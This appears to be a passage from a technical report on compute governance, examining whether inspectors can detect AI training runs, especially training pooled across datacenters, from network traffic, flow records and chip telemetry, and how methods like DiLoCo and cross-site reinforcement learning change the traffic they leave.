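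In the first setup, three worker computers calculated gradients and sent them to a fourth, which combined them. Each worker sent 102 megabytes per round, and ten rounds took about 25 seconds. The sizing formula gives an average of 326 megabits per second per worker, close to the 340 that Luangsomboon and colleagues measured.

The workers sent almost nothing while they ran a batch of images forward through the model. As they worked backward to calculate gradients, each layer produced its own burst of traffic. The largest layers came first, so traffic in each round started heavy and fell in steps. An observer with fine enough measurements could learn something about the model's structure as well as the length of each round.

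Luangsomboon and colleagues describe this with a peak-to-mean ratio that depends on the length of the time window:

peak-to-mean ratio = most bytes sent in any window ÷ (average rate × window length)

For a single worker, the busiest 5 milliseconds contained about 60 times as much traffic as an average 5 milliseconds. This peak-to-average ratio was above 100 for windows shorter than a millisecond. In a second setup, the four computers passed gradients around a ring in smaller pieces, and the ratio fell below 40 for windows longer than 3 milliseconds.

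A 15-second reading would cover about six of these rounds and average out the bursts. The same averaging occurred in the two-node experiment, where ordinary training appeared as a flat line at about 2 gigabytes per second, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin explain that the actual traffic was a series of spikes near the full speed of the link. Their alarms therefore responded to the volume of ordinary training, and the experiment didn't test whether its rhythm would help detect it.

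How often an inspector needs to sample a datacenter link depends on how often the sites synchronize. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange data at every step, the inspector needs readings every few seconds to see separate bursts. If they exchange data every 100 steps, a burst begins about every 1,000 seconds, and 15-second readings give more than 60 points per cycle. Less frequent exchanges therefore make training harder to detect by traffic volume but make its rhythm easier to sample, at least while the exchanges remain short bursts. Some newer variants, such as the one in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), spread the exchanges out.

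Training a large language model may not produce gaps in traffic as clean as ResNet-50's, even inside one cluster. *HyGra* (2026), which presents a simulator for language-model training networks, describes traffic that repeats regularly but also has long steady phases. With pipeline parallelism, bandwidth stays constant once every group of chips is busy, and fluctuates mainly while the pipeline fills or empties. A detector that looks for alternating bursts and silence could miss the steady phases.

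Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, profiled a benchmark based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a larger cluster, in Japan, with 800 Nvidia H100 GPUs. On 256 of those GPUs, 72 percent of communication time overlapped with computation. For the GPU they profiled, pipeline transfers took 91 percent of the time spent in communication operations, and the all-reduce for data parallelism took less than 4 percent. These figures measure time rather than bytes, but they fit the earlier estimate that gradient exchange is a small share of the traffic inside a cluster.

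The pattern of training traffic also depends on the type of model. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) compares BERT, GPT-2, Llama, DeepSeek and two image models. It reports similar network behavior among models of the same type and differences between types. A rule derived from ResNet-50 may therefore fail on a language model. The number of machines and how they divide the work also change the traffic.

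Konishi and colleagues calculated network-card rates over roughly 60 seconds and warn that this smooths out bursts shorter than a second. Heavy use was still visible, with two large jobs peaking at 22.6 and 18.9 gigabytes per second on a single port. The switch counters added up all the traffic in their part of the cluster, so they couldn't separate one job from another. During one of those peaks, traffic between the switches and the machines swung between 255 and 627 gigabytes per second within a few seconds while another job was using the same switches.

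Those measurements already excluded storage traffic, which the cluster carries on a separate physical network to keep it from interfering with training. A datacenter link may well carry both kinds of traffic, so a total for the link has the same weakness as the switch counters. The inspector would need either readings from individual machines or a way to extract one repeating signal from the total.

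### Classifiers for encrypted traffic

An inspector could give a program labeled examples and let it learn which combinations of features indicate training, instead of choosing a threshold by hand. Oyaniyi, Mallik and colleagues tried this on federated learning in *Fingerprinting AI Applications and Phases in Edge-Assisted Distributed Learning and Inference*. In federated learning, several devices train on private data and send only model parameters to a server, which combines them and returns a new version. Low-communication training between sites has much the same structure.

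The test used three small Nvidia Jetson computers, one as the server and two as clients. The clients trained an image classifier and a model that recognizes human activity from sensor data. For inference, the system ran YOLO, which finds objects in pictures. The observer could not read packet contents and used features such as the volume sent each way, the ratio between the two directions, transfer speed and delay.

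One classifier separated learning from inference with 100 percent accuracy. A second identified four phases of learning with 95.9 percent accuracy: downloading the model, training it locally, uploading the update and evaluating the result. It recognized local training and uploads almost perfectly but sometimes confused downloads with evaluation, since a small model download can resemble the messages sent during evaluation. In a separate comparison, accuracy on the phases was 97.8 percent when the devices worked synchronously and 97.3 percent when they didn't.

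The result for asynchronous devices is encouraging for detection, because two sites might not start every exchange at the same moment. Oyaniyi and colleagues argue that the perfect score reflects a natural difference between learning and inference rather than the laboratory setup. But the inference model, YOLO, was different from both models being trained, so the classifier could have learned to recognize YOLO's traffic rather than inference in general. A better test would use the same models for training and inference, then try the classifier on models it had never seen.

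Classifiers can also recognize ordinary datacenter programs under good conditions. In *Application identification in data centres*, Popeanga (2025) recorded three benchmark workloads and calculated 203 features for each network connection. Conventional machine-learning methods identified all three workloads with perfect accuracy. None of the workloads was AI training, and the method relied on separating the traffic into individual connections, which an inspector outside an encrypted tunnel generally can't do. Popeanga found no earlier literature devoted to classifying application traffic inside datacenters.

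Researchers have also tried to identify a model's architecture from its traffic, which is harder than detecting whether training is taking place. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) found that encrypted traffic can reveal which kind of model the devices are training, and called for attacks that work in more diverse network conditions. *FLARE* (2025) used packet-level statistics from encrypted Wi-Fi to distinguish image-oriented convolutional networks from recurrent networks, which process sequences. But *FLINT* (2026), which used 5G radio signals without access to individual packets, found that coarse communication statistics were not enough to distinguish modern model families.

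An inspector outside an encrypted tunnel is between these two positions and sees packet-level detail only for the combined stream. Results from clean packet captures on each device shouldn't be applied to this case without a new test.

High accuracy figures in this field deserve some suspicion. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed machine-learning classifiers for encrypted traffic and found that most had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic, because researchers relied on old datasets. This doesn't invalidate the federated-learning tests, whose researchers collected their own data, but it shows how easily a classifier can score highly by using information that an inspector would never have.

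None of these experiments put training, inference and storage traffic together on one long-distance link. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls for more research on whether any method can detect distributed training from internet traffic, and says the problem seems to favor evaders.

### Tests that measure the chips

The strongest recent tests of whether training can be told from inference take readings from GPUs rather than from the network between machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, taken once per second. They include power, temperature, memory use and the data entering and leaving the chip over its connection to the host computer. The 1,404 runs, on nine GPU models, included language-model training and inference, rendering, scientific computing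 and cryptocurrency mining.

The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate, with a false alarm rate of 3.06 percent. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on entire workloads and GPU models withheld from its training data. For undisguised workloads, its accuracy on the withheld kinds averaged 97.6 percent. This test is a much better guide to performance on new workloads than testing a threshold on the same runs used to choose it.

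Even so, a false alarm rate near 3 percent would be a nuisance in continuous use. The classifier judged 30-second windows, and a day has 2,880 of them, so one GPU doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were spread evenly. An inspector would have to combine results from many windows and many chips before accusing anyone, and that helps less if the same unusual workload is misclassified every time. The network experiments would face the same problem, but their samples are too narrow to show its size.

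Chip readings also require trust in the operator, who could forge them unless the hardware prevents it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead measured electrical current with an external probe. From 930 five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to the classifier. The weight update at the end of a training step was particularly recognizable. An inspector using such a probe would still need physical access to the equipment, which a tap on an outside fiber doesn't require.

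A use-based link rule would allow two sites to train separate models but not to train one model together. If chips at both sites are training, telemetry from the chips can't distinguish these cases by itself. The inspector could check whether bursts on the link coincide with weight updates at both sites, but none of these experiments tried that.

The chip readings are more useful when they show no training at one of the sites. Traffic on the link then can't be gradient exchange between the two sites, however large or regular it is. This test can miss reinforcement learning, because a site that only generates rollouts is doing inference.

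## Recognizing training jobs from flow records in a working cloud

Cloud companies already identify training jobs from their network records, on thousands of chips at a time, to find faults. They usually can't see their customers' code or models, so when a job slows down, the traffic may be the best evidence of what went wrong. An inspector facing encrypted traffic is in a similar position, but might know much less about the network than the cloud company does.

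*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a field test. The system, designed by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, has run on a production training platform since October 2024. It uses flow records to reconstruct what each customer's job is doing, without reading any payload. But the evidence comes from inside a cluster, where an observer can see far more than on an encrypted link between sites.

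### How LLMPrism finds a job

Every chip on the platform has its own network address. LLMPrism puts any two chips that exchange a flow in the same group, so chips connected by a chain of flows also end up together. Chips in different jobs don't need to communicate, so each group should belong to a single job.

One job can still produce several groups. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which covers a similar system at Alibaba Cloud, explains why. Chips in the same server exchange data over fast internal connections, which never touch the network. Between servers, each chip normally sends only to chips in the same position in other servers. If the first chip has data for another server's second chip, the software passes the data to the second chip in its own server, which then sends it over the network.

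Liu and colleagues give the example of a 512-chip job on servers with eight chips each. The job runs eight copies of the model, each split into eight pipeline stages with one server per stage. In the flow records, this job would look like eight unconnected groups of 64 chips. LLMPrism uses a map of the cluster to detect that all eight groups occupy the same 64 servers, and merges them into one job.

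Traffic inside each group is also very regular. A chip in this example has 64 possible destinations but exchanges data with only nine, and they stay the same from step to step. That number matches its seven counterparts in the other copies plus its two neighbors in the pipeline.

Next, LLMPrism splits the flows between each pair of chips into training steps. Flows within a step follow one another closely, and a longer gap comes before the next step. The system looks for changes in the gaps, so it doesn't need to know the length of a step in advance. This works only if the records separate individual transfers, which ordinary router logs may not do.

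Flow sizes then show what kind of traffic each pair is exchanging. Pipeline transfers carry small, same-shaped pieces of the batch one after another, so the same flow size keeps recurring. Data-parallel exchanges carry gradients from different layers, which the software packs into chunks of various sizes. A pair is therefore probably exchanging pipeline traffic if its flow sizes vary little, and gradients if they vary a lot.

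A refinement step corrects labeling mistakes by checking the pairs against each other. Two chips in the same data-parallel group hold the same layers, so they make no pipeline transfers to each other, and a pipeline label between them must be wrong. LLMPrism can then order each chip's transfers and mark where one training step ends and the next begins. Engineers use this timeline to see which chips are delaying a job.

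### How well it worked

LLMPrism found 19 training jobs from one minute of flow records covering 2,880 chips. Jiang and colleagues checked these jobs by hand with tenants inside the company.

LLMPrism was tested on five jobs of 1,024 chips each. Before refinement, it identified the type of parallelism with 96 percent accuracy from one minute of records and 99.61 percent from ten minutes. Refinement raised the accuracy to 100 percent. Longer records probably help because a minute may contain very few steps. Liu and colleagues report that a typical step on Alibaba's cloud lasts about 30 seconds.

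The reconstructed timeline was accurate to within 0.3 percent, or about a tenth of a second on a 30-second step. That figure comes from a single 1,024-chip job, so it is weaker evidence than the count of 19 jobs.

These results show that large training jobs leave a clear structure in flow records, and that a program can recover it within minutes on a shared production system without inspecting the payload. This is an advance on the laboratory measurements of bursts.

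### What the platform made easy

The test did not check whether LLMPrism can tell training from other workloads, which is the problem an inspector would care about most. Jiang and colleagues already knew that the platform was running training, so LLMPrism could treat every group as a training job and only had to separate the jobs from one another. The test included no groups that were serving users or copying files, so it can't produce a false alarm rate.

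Inference might well pass the first stages of the method. An operator who splits a large model among several servers to answer requests also creates a fixed group of chips that exchange traffic constantly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly argues that signs of parallelism in traffic inside a server or pod may not distinguish training from inference, because both benefit from it. If the inference servers passed intermediate results of similar sizes down a pipeline, LLMPrism's size test could label them as pipeline traffic from a training job.

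The absence of data-parallel exchanges would be a better clue that a job is inference, since separate copies of a model don't need to exchange gradients to answer requests. But LLMPrism infers those exchanges from varied flow sizes, which storage traffic also has. Someone would have to test the rule on both kinds of traffic before an inspector could rely on it.

Storage traffic can also disrupt the grouping step, which would join two unrelated jobs if both read files from the same storage server and those flows appear in the records. Training clusters often avoid this by putting storage on a separate network, as in the cluster Konishi and colleagues studied. On a datacenter link, one backup service could connect thousands of machines at both sites that have nothing else in common. An inspector would need to ignore weak or occasional connections, using a cutoff that nobody has tested.

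LLMPrism also ran on a cooperative platform, which assigned an address to every chip, kept an accurate map of which chips were in which server, and had no reason to hide jobs from its own monitoring. A cloud company normally has these conditions already, but an inspector would depend on the operator whose compliance is in question to provide them.

### Systems at other operators

Alibaba's SkeletonHunter recovers much of the same structure without flow records, using the throughput of each network card averaged over one second. It has run since March 2024 on a training cloud with more than 40,000 chips and about 2,000 jobs at a time. Its operators can't see customers' models, and for privacy, security and stability reasons they chose not to modify the communication software inside customers' containers.

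Cards that do the same work in different copies of the model have similar burst cycles. SkeletonHunter converts each card's throughput into a frequency spectrum that changes over time, then groups cards with similar spectra. It requires the groups to be about the same size and puts no two cards from one server in the same group. It orders the pipeline stages by when the same burst reaches them, earliest first.

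SkeletonHunter starts with a large advantage because the cloud's control system tells it which cards belong to each job, so it only has to find the structure within a job. Its 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall are for finding network failures, not for recognizing training. Liu and colleagues also warn that the inferred structure may be wrong when customers are debugging or using new forms of parallelism, which developers who pool chips across sites are quite likely to use.

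Other monitoring tools collect data from further inside the customer's software. *Mycroft* (2025), for instance, traces dependencies within the collective communication that training jobs use. This gives engineers more detail than flow records do, but an inspector could not get that detail from the network alone.

The published systems that separate training from serving use measurements other than flow records. Rahman and Tajdari, for example, trained a GPU classifier on 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. Neither LLMPrism nor SkeletonHunter has been tested on a comparable mix. Outside researchers can't easily run such a test, partly because they lack data. Popeanga notes that public packet captures from datacenters are scarce because commercial workloads and user data are confidential.

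A trial on GÉANT, a European research backbone that carries scientific data over long distances, gives some idea of what happens when the traffic of interest is rare. In *Using Graph Neural Networks for network traffic categorisation*, Meijer (2025) tried to identify transfers for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) experiments in an hour of flow records. A neural network converted each flow's endpoints, timing, size and other fields into a numerical fingerprint, and a clustering program grouped similar fingerprints.

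In the first trial, half of the flows were LHC traffic. One cluster captured 94.1 percent of the LHC flows, although roughly a third of the cluster was something else. (One of Meijer's slides labels the 94.1 percent as precision, the share of the cluster that was LHC traffic. That can't be right, because the cluster contained 1.63 million flows and the whole sample had only 1.14 million LHC flows.)

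The second trial used all 64 million flows from the hour, of which 1.8 percent were LHC traffic. The purest cluster was 62.7 percent LHC traffic, so flagging every flow in it would have been wrong more than a third of the time. Its size implies that it held only about two-fifths of the LHC flows. The trial also replaced individual addresses with the numbers of whole networks, so the rarity of LHC traffic may not be the only reason for the worse result.

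None of this was AI training, and a pooled run might stand out more because it sends so much data through the same machines. But GÉANT is a working long-distance network whose operators could see the endpoints, and nobody was trying to hide. Even so, the scientists who use such networks are developing a scheme to label their packets with the experiment's name.

### What would survive on a shared encrypted link

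Popeanga describes three levels at which an observer can divide network traffic. The observer needs the addresses and port numbers of each connection to study one application, but only the addresses to study one machine. To study a whole cluster, the observer can use all the traffic together. A tunnel between two gateways removes the first two levels and leaves an outside inspector with only the combined traffic.

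LLMPrism's spatial cues don't work on traffic tunneled between two gateways. Its grouping step would find a single pair, the two gateways, whether the link carried one training job or a thousand unrelated services. The cluster map would be useless without chip addresses to look up. The flow-size test would also fail, because the tunnel hides where one flow ends and another begins.

Some networks label each job's traffic, which might replace part of this information. *ScaleAcross* (2026), a design for training across several datacenters, gives each training job its own virtual network number. In its tests, machines with different numbers could not reach each other. If the label remained readable on the link, an inspector could separate the jobs without knowing any chip's address. But an encrypted tunnel around the virtual network would hide the label, and the operator chooses the numbers anyway.

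Flow records collected before traffic enters the tunnel would restore the spatial pattern. They might make the pooled-training question easier than the one LLMPrism answered, because the inspector would mainly need to know whether any group of training chips included chips at both sites. If gradients traveled directly between chips at the two sites, the records would link those chips into one group. If a developer instead combined each site's gradients on a few machines and sent only the totals across, the records would have to cover each site's local network as well as the link.

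Timing cues survive tunneling better, because a tunnel preserves the timing and volume of the traffic inside it unless it adds padding or sends at a constant rate. If one training job dominates the link and exchanges gradients in bursts, the gaps between steps should still be visible in the link's total traffic. Pipeline traffic would be harder to recognize because it has long steady phases.

Repeated volume is another useful cue. *FlowPulse* (Krebs, Gavrilenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that an all-reduce involves the same machines and the same amount of data in every step, so each link in a training network should carry nearly the same volume each time. It measures the total volume of each exchange, which varies less than peak speed when some machines start late. In a simulated network with 32 switches connected to the training machines, the volume was regular enough to reveal a link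 that corrupted 1.5 percent of its packets.

Detecting repeated volume on a datacenter link wouldn't require endpoint addresses. However, FlowPulse relies on the training software to tag the packets in each exchange, and on the network to prioritize those packets over all other traffic. An inspector outside a tunnel has no such tags and would have to find the repeating volume within a changing total.

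Averaging over many steps could reveal bursts that are too small to see individually. Suppose the trillion-parameter run, with a 10-second step, sends each 16-terabit exchange in a one-second burst over a link with a capacity of 16 petabits per second. If other traffic varies randomly by 1 percent of capacity, or 160 terabits per second, a single burst is invisible. But a day has 8,640 steps, and averaging the readings from the same point in each step would divide the random variation by the square root of that number, leaving about 1.7 terabits per second. The burst would then be about nine times as large as the remaining variation. With an exchange every 100 steps, a day would have only 86 bursts, and each would be about as large as the variation left after averaging.

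This calculation favors the inspector because it assumes that the step length stays constant and that other traffic is unrelated from one step to the next. In practice, step times drift, and a scheduled backup wouldn't average out. Research on electrical power suggests that the drift, at least, is manageable. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tracked drifting step times in the simulated power use of a whole datacenter. They detected at least 96 percent of training runs against a declared inference workload, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, when the operator didn't try to hide the training. A similar tracker might work on total link traffic, but the mix of services on a commercial link could be much less predictable than the workload in that simulation.

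Even a clear rhythm on the link wouldn't identify the machines that produced it. A method based on SkeletonHunter's might identify them without flow records, using byte counters from the network cards at both sites. If each site holds copies of the same model, cards that do the same work should have matching burst cycles, even at different sites. An inspector could look for those matches and check whether the link has the same rhythm.

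Matching cycles alone would be weak evidence, because two separate jobs might train similar models on identical hardware. The inspector would need readings from both ends, taken with synchronized clocks, to check that the cycles stayed aligned for hours, since unrelated jobs should drift apart. Konishi and colleagues had a similar gap in their data when a large job spanned both halves of their cluster and they had switch counters for only one half.

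## Low-communication training between sites and the traffic it leaves

An inspector can match bursts at two sites only if the link carries bursts. Developers have reason to avoid large bursts even without inspection, because chips may sit idle until an exchange finishes. Google DeepMind has published three versions of a training method called DiLoCo, each meant to make training across distant sites more practical. Together they also weaken the three cues an inspector would look for: the volume of traffic, the regular timing of bursts, and the endpoints that exchange them.

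Some of the evidence here comes from real training runs between sites rather than from laboratory tests. The developers measured the runs' speed and how much data they sent, but didn't record traffic on the links as an inspector would, so most of the traffic patterns below are inferred from how the methods work.

### DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng et al., 2023) introduced the original method. Every site starts a round with the same weights and trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Each site then subtracts its new weights from its starting weights, which gives the net change in each parameter over all H steps. The sites average these differences, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared starting weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds. Every site begins the next round with the resulting weights.

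In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 15.02. Conventional data-parallel training with the same amount of computing reached 15.30 and communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher when workers exchanged differences every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

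DiLoCo reduces total traffic by a factor of H but leaves each exchange as large as before. The link carries a large burst in both directions, then nothing from the training run until the next round, and the same sites take part each time. This pattern set off the alarm in the two-node laboratory test.

### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* describes the second version, which makes three changes. First, it divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and sends them at different times. With two fragments and H at 100, the first crosses the link at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each fragment still crosses every 100 steps, so the total traffic doesn't change, but the bursts are smaller and more frequent. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak is one-eighth as high.

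The second change lets the sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result into their own weights a few steps later. On a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the error by less than 0.2 percent. A developer can therefore send a fragment slowly. Two sites can also wait for different numbers of steps, so the inspector can't assume that both will apply an update at the same time.

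The third change is to send 4-bit values. In a test with a billion-parameter model and 250 billion tokens, data-parallel training exchanged 4,418 terabytes, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes and reached the same final error. The longer interval between exchanges accounts for a factor of 100 and the smaller values for a factor of 4.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* also mentions an extreme version that would send a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters. This would eliminate the bursts, but the paper's experiments used only fragments made of whole layers.

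### Decoupled DiLoCo

Both earlier versions make every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) removes this wait, mainly so that a hardware failure at one site does not stop the others.

Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. After every step it sends a short status message to a central program called the syncer. The syncer waits until enough learners have reported (one was enough in most of the experiments), then allows a short grace period for others. It collects the same fragment from each learner that reported, combines the copies, and sends the updated fragment back. The learners keep training in the meantime and overwrite their own copy of the fragment when the update arrives.

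The experiments split the model into 24 fragments and sent one at every step, so the whole model crossed the network every 24 steps. Fragments made of whole layers can differ greatly in size, so the team sorted individual blocks of weights by size and packed them into nearly equal fragments. This lowers the peak bandwidth and removes a size pattern that an inspector could have used.

The link should still carry one larger transfer every 24 steps, because the embedding, a table that turns pieces of text into numbers, gets its own fragment, which is much larger than the rest. A developer could also remove this irregularity by splitting large blocks across fragments. The team tried this and found that it worked about as well, but chose not to use it because it was more complicated and harder to debug.

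The steadier traffic can still contain bursts if the link is fast. The table applies each method to the earlier trillion-parameter example, with 10-second steps and 16-bit values, on a 400-gigabit-per-second link. It assumes that Streaming DiLoCo uses 36 fragments, as it would for a 108-layer model with three layers per fragment, and that Decoupled DiLoCo's fragments are equal in size.

| Method | Data per transfer, each way | Time to send | Time between transfers | Average rate, each way |
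|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, H of 100 | 2 TB | 40 s | 1,000 s | 16 Gbit/s |
| Streaming DiLoCo, H of 100 | 56 GB | 1.1 s | 28 s | 16 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, H of 24 | 83 GB | 1.7 s | 10 s | 67 Gbit/s |

Decoupled DiLoCo has the highest average of the three because it exchanges the whole model about four times as often. An inspector who measured this link every second could still see a pulse at each training step. On a link limited to only 67 gigabits per second, the pulses would merge into a constant flow.

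The endpoints change more, because learners don't communicate with each other directly except when one needs to recover after a failure. The syncer is divided into one part per learner and runs on ordinary servers without AI chips. An inspector searching flow records for direct exchanges between training chips at two sites might find none, and would have to trace the connections through these servers.

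Recovery produces a different kind of traffic. After a long absence from training, a learner copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner. Together these are about three times as much data as the weights alone. The transfer goes in one direction and would look much like a checkpoint backup.

### How much bandwidth the method needs

Decoupled DiLoCo simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model and calculated how fast the network must be to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time.

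| Method | 2 datacenters, 1-second steps | 2 datacenters, 5-second steps | 8 datacenters, 1-second steps | 8 datacenters, 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 113 Gbit/s | 23 Gbit/s | 198 Gbit/s | 40 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 1.9 Gbit/s | 0.39 Gbit/s | 3.3 Gbit/s | 0.68 Gbit/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit values | 0.49 Gbit/s | 0.10 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | 0.17 Gbit/s |

The most quoted figures, 198 and 0.84 gigabits per second, are for eight datacenters. The simulation passes data around a ring, which requires 1.75 times as much bandwidth for eight sites as for two. For a link between two sites, the figures are 113 and 1.9 gigabits per second, and the second falls to 0.49 with 4-bit values.

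These figures are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. The sizing formula gives about 3.3 gigabits per second each way for sending one twenty-fourth of the model each second at 16 bits per value, which is more than the 1.9 gigabits per second simulated for two datacenters.

Decoupled DiLoCo also tested values with fewer bits on a 2-billion-parameter model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the error by only 0.09 percent, but 2 bits raised it by 32 percent and 1 bit by 83 percent. Four bits seems close to the limit for such simple rounding, although more elaborate compression might do better.

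### The run across four US regions

The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one using the same method with all the learners in one datacenter.

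Douillard reports that low-communication training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization. That ratio exaggerates the practical advantage because, as the team acknowledges, the conventional run had no extra bandwidth reserved for it, and any serious attempt would reserve some. The more useful result for an inspector is that 2 to 5 gigabits per second was enough, since this is less than a three-millionth of the capacity Meta reports between a pair of its AI regions.

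The team reported speed for the 12-billion-parameter run but measured quality on other models. The largest of these, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for data-parallel training, and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 56.2. The averages in the announcement, 64.1 and 64.4 percent, are also for Gemma 4 models, not the 12-billion-parameter run. Good quality at 9 billion parameters makes good quality at 12 billion likely, but it is weaker evidence about quality at a trillion.

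Covenant-72B, at 72 billion parameters, is probably the largest published pretraining run between sites with infrequent exchanges. Each participant's upload speed was far below Google's 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so a larger model doesn't always mean a busier link.

### Reinforcement learning split between sites

When a developer splits reinforcement learning between sites, new weights travel to the machines that generate rollouts, and those machines send back many small records. Wei (2026), in slides from the National University of Singapore, calculates that an ideal 100-gigabit link can carry the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in about 11 seconds.

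*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that split the work this way over the public internet to train a 32-billion-parameter model. The company Prime Intellect updated the model on its own cluster while volunteers around the world generated rollouts. Each new version of the weights came from eight optimizer steps, which took the cluster about 22 minutes in one of the two main experiments. The weights were 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach all the volunteers, at about 590 megabits per second.

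Each round used 4,096 rollouts. If every rollout ran to 10,000 tokens, the longest target length, the text would take up about 82 megabytes at 2 bytes per token, roughly 1/750 the size of the weights. Far more data therefore went to the rollout machines than came back. Yet those machines did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster, so a site that sends back very little data can supply most of the computing power.

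The volunteers' machines downloaded weights from relay servers and uploaded rollouts as files to remote storage, without connecting directly to the training cluster. In flow records at a volunteer's site, this traffic would have looked like ordinary file transfers.

#### Sending only the weights that changed

Developers have since found that they rarely need to send all the weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stay unchanged from one reinforcement learning step to the next.

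This happens because of rounding. The training software keeps 32-bit weights, but the machines that generate text use a 16-bit format, where a change shows up only if it is at least about 1/256 of the weight's size. In these experiments, reinforcement learning changes weights by around 0.000003 per step, so a weight of 0.1 would need about 130 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed. The trainer can therefore send just the few 16-bit values that changed, and the receiver can reconstruct the new model exactly.

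In a live test over the internet with 7-billion-parameter models, Miahi and Belilovsky sent an average of 108 megabytes per update instead of 14 gigabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reduction, about 100-fold, for a system meant for links between datacenters. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a third such system, which can send changes to the model directly within a cluster or through shared storage between clusters.

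The saving depends on small updates, so it wouldn't carry over automatically to pretraining, which usually changes the weights much faster.

#### Composer 2

The largest of these runs is by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions. After every training step, the training cluster uploaded the changes in the model's weights to a shared folder in Amazon's cloud storage. They compressed to "a handful of gigabytes", while the full model would take about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight. Clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the changes and generated rollouts, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

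Fireworks AI ran those clusters, and its *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives figures for a similar setup, in which a full copy of the model is 1,024 gibibytes and the changes between versions average 20.3 gibibytes. Fireworks AI sells this service, but Cursor's account supports the main point.

The system also sends a full copy periodically, every 25 steps in an example in Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*. If a step took ten minutes and the other figures stayed the same, each receiving site would download about 22 gigabytes every ten minutes and 1.1 terabytes about every four hours. Traffic would average about 0.9 gigabits per second, with large peaks at fairly regular intervals.

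The return traffic may be larger than the generated text alone. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the rollout machines send the trainer a record of which experts (parts of the model) they used in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the trainer repeats those choices. In a model with 60 such layers and eight experts chosen in each, that adds 480 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, or about 41 million tokens, would produce about 39 gigabytes before compression. This could exceed the weight changes sent the other way, so an inspector can't assume that the heavier traffic is always the weights.

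#### Several training sites

A developer can also divide the updating itself among several sites. To do this, Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with their rounding method and tested the combination with four trainers. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it cut each exchange from 30.5 to 1.77 gigabytes per trainer, and the model learned about as well as with ordinary DiLoCo.

The trainers could wait only four or eight steps between exchanges, because the rollouts come from the last shared version of the model and become outdated as each trainer's copy diverges from it. This kind of reinforcement learning needs much more frequent exchanges than pretraining, which can go hundreds of steps between them, so an inspector has more repetitions to average.

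### Confirmed runs across sites

These developers have published enough detail to give some idea of the traffic. Other large companies may well train across sites without publishing as much detail.

| Run | Largest model | Work divided between sites | Reported traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion parameters | Pretraining in four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth between regions |
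| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Pretraining over the internet | Up to 110 Mbit/s of upload per participant |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Rollouts worldwide, updates on one cluster | 62 GB of weights per broadcast |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | Rollouts worldwide, updates on separate machines | 108 MB of changed weights per update |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Rollouts in the US and Europe, updates on one cluster | A few GB of changed weights per step |

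The two pretraining runs clearly count as pooled training because every site helped compute the updates. Composer 2 is much larger, but it shows that a developer can move rollouts to other sites, which is easier than splitting the work of computing updates across sites.

### Which regularities remain

Traffic volume is a poor way to identify any of these runs on a large commercial link. Even Google's run, at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, generates little traffic compared with the petabyte-a-day backup.

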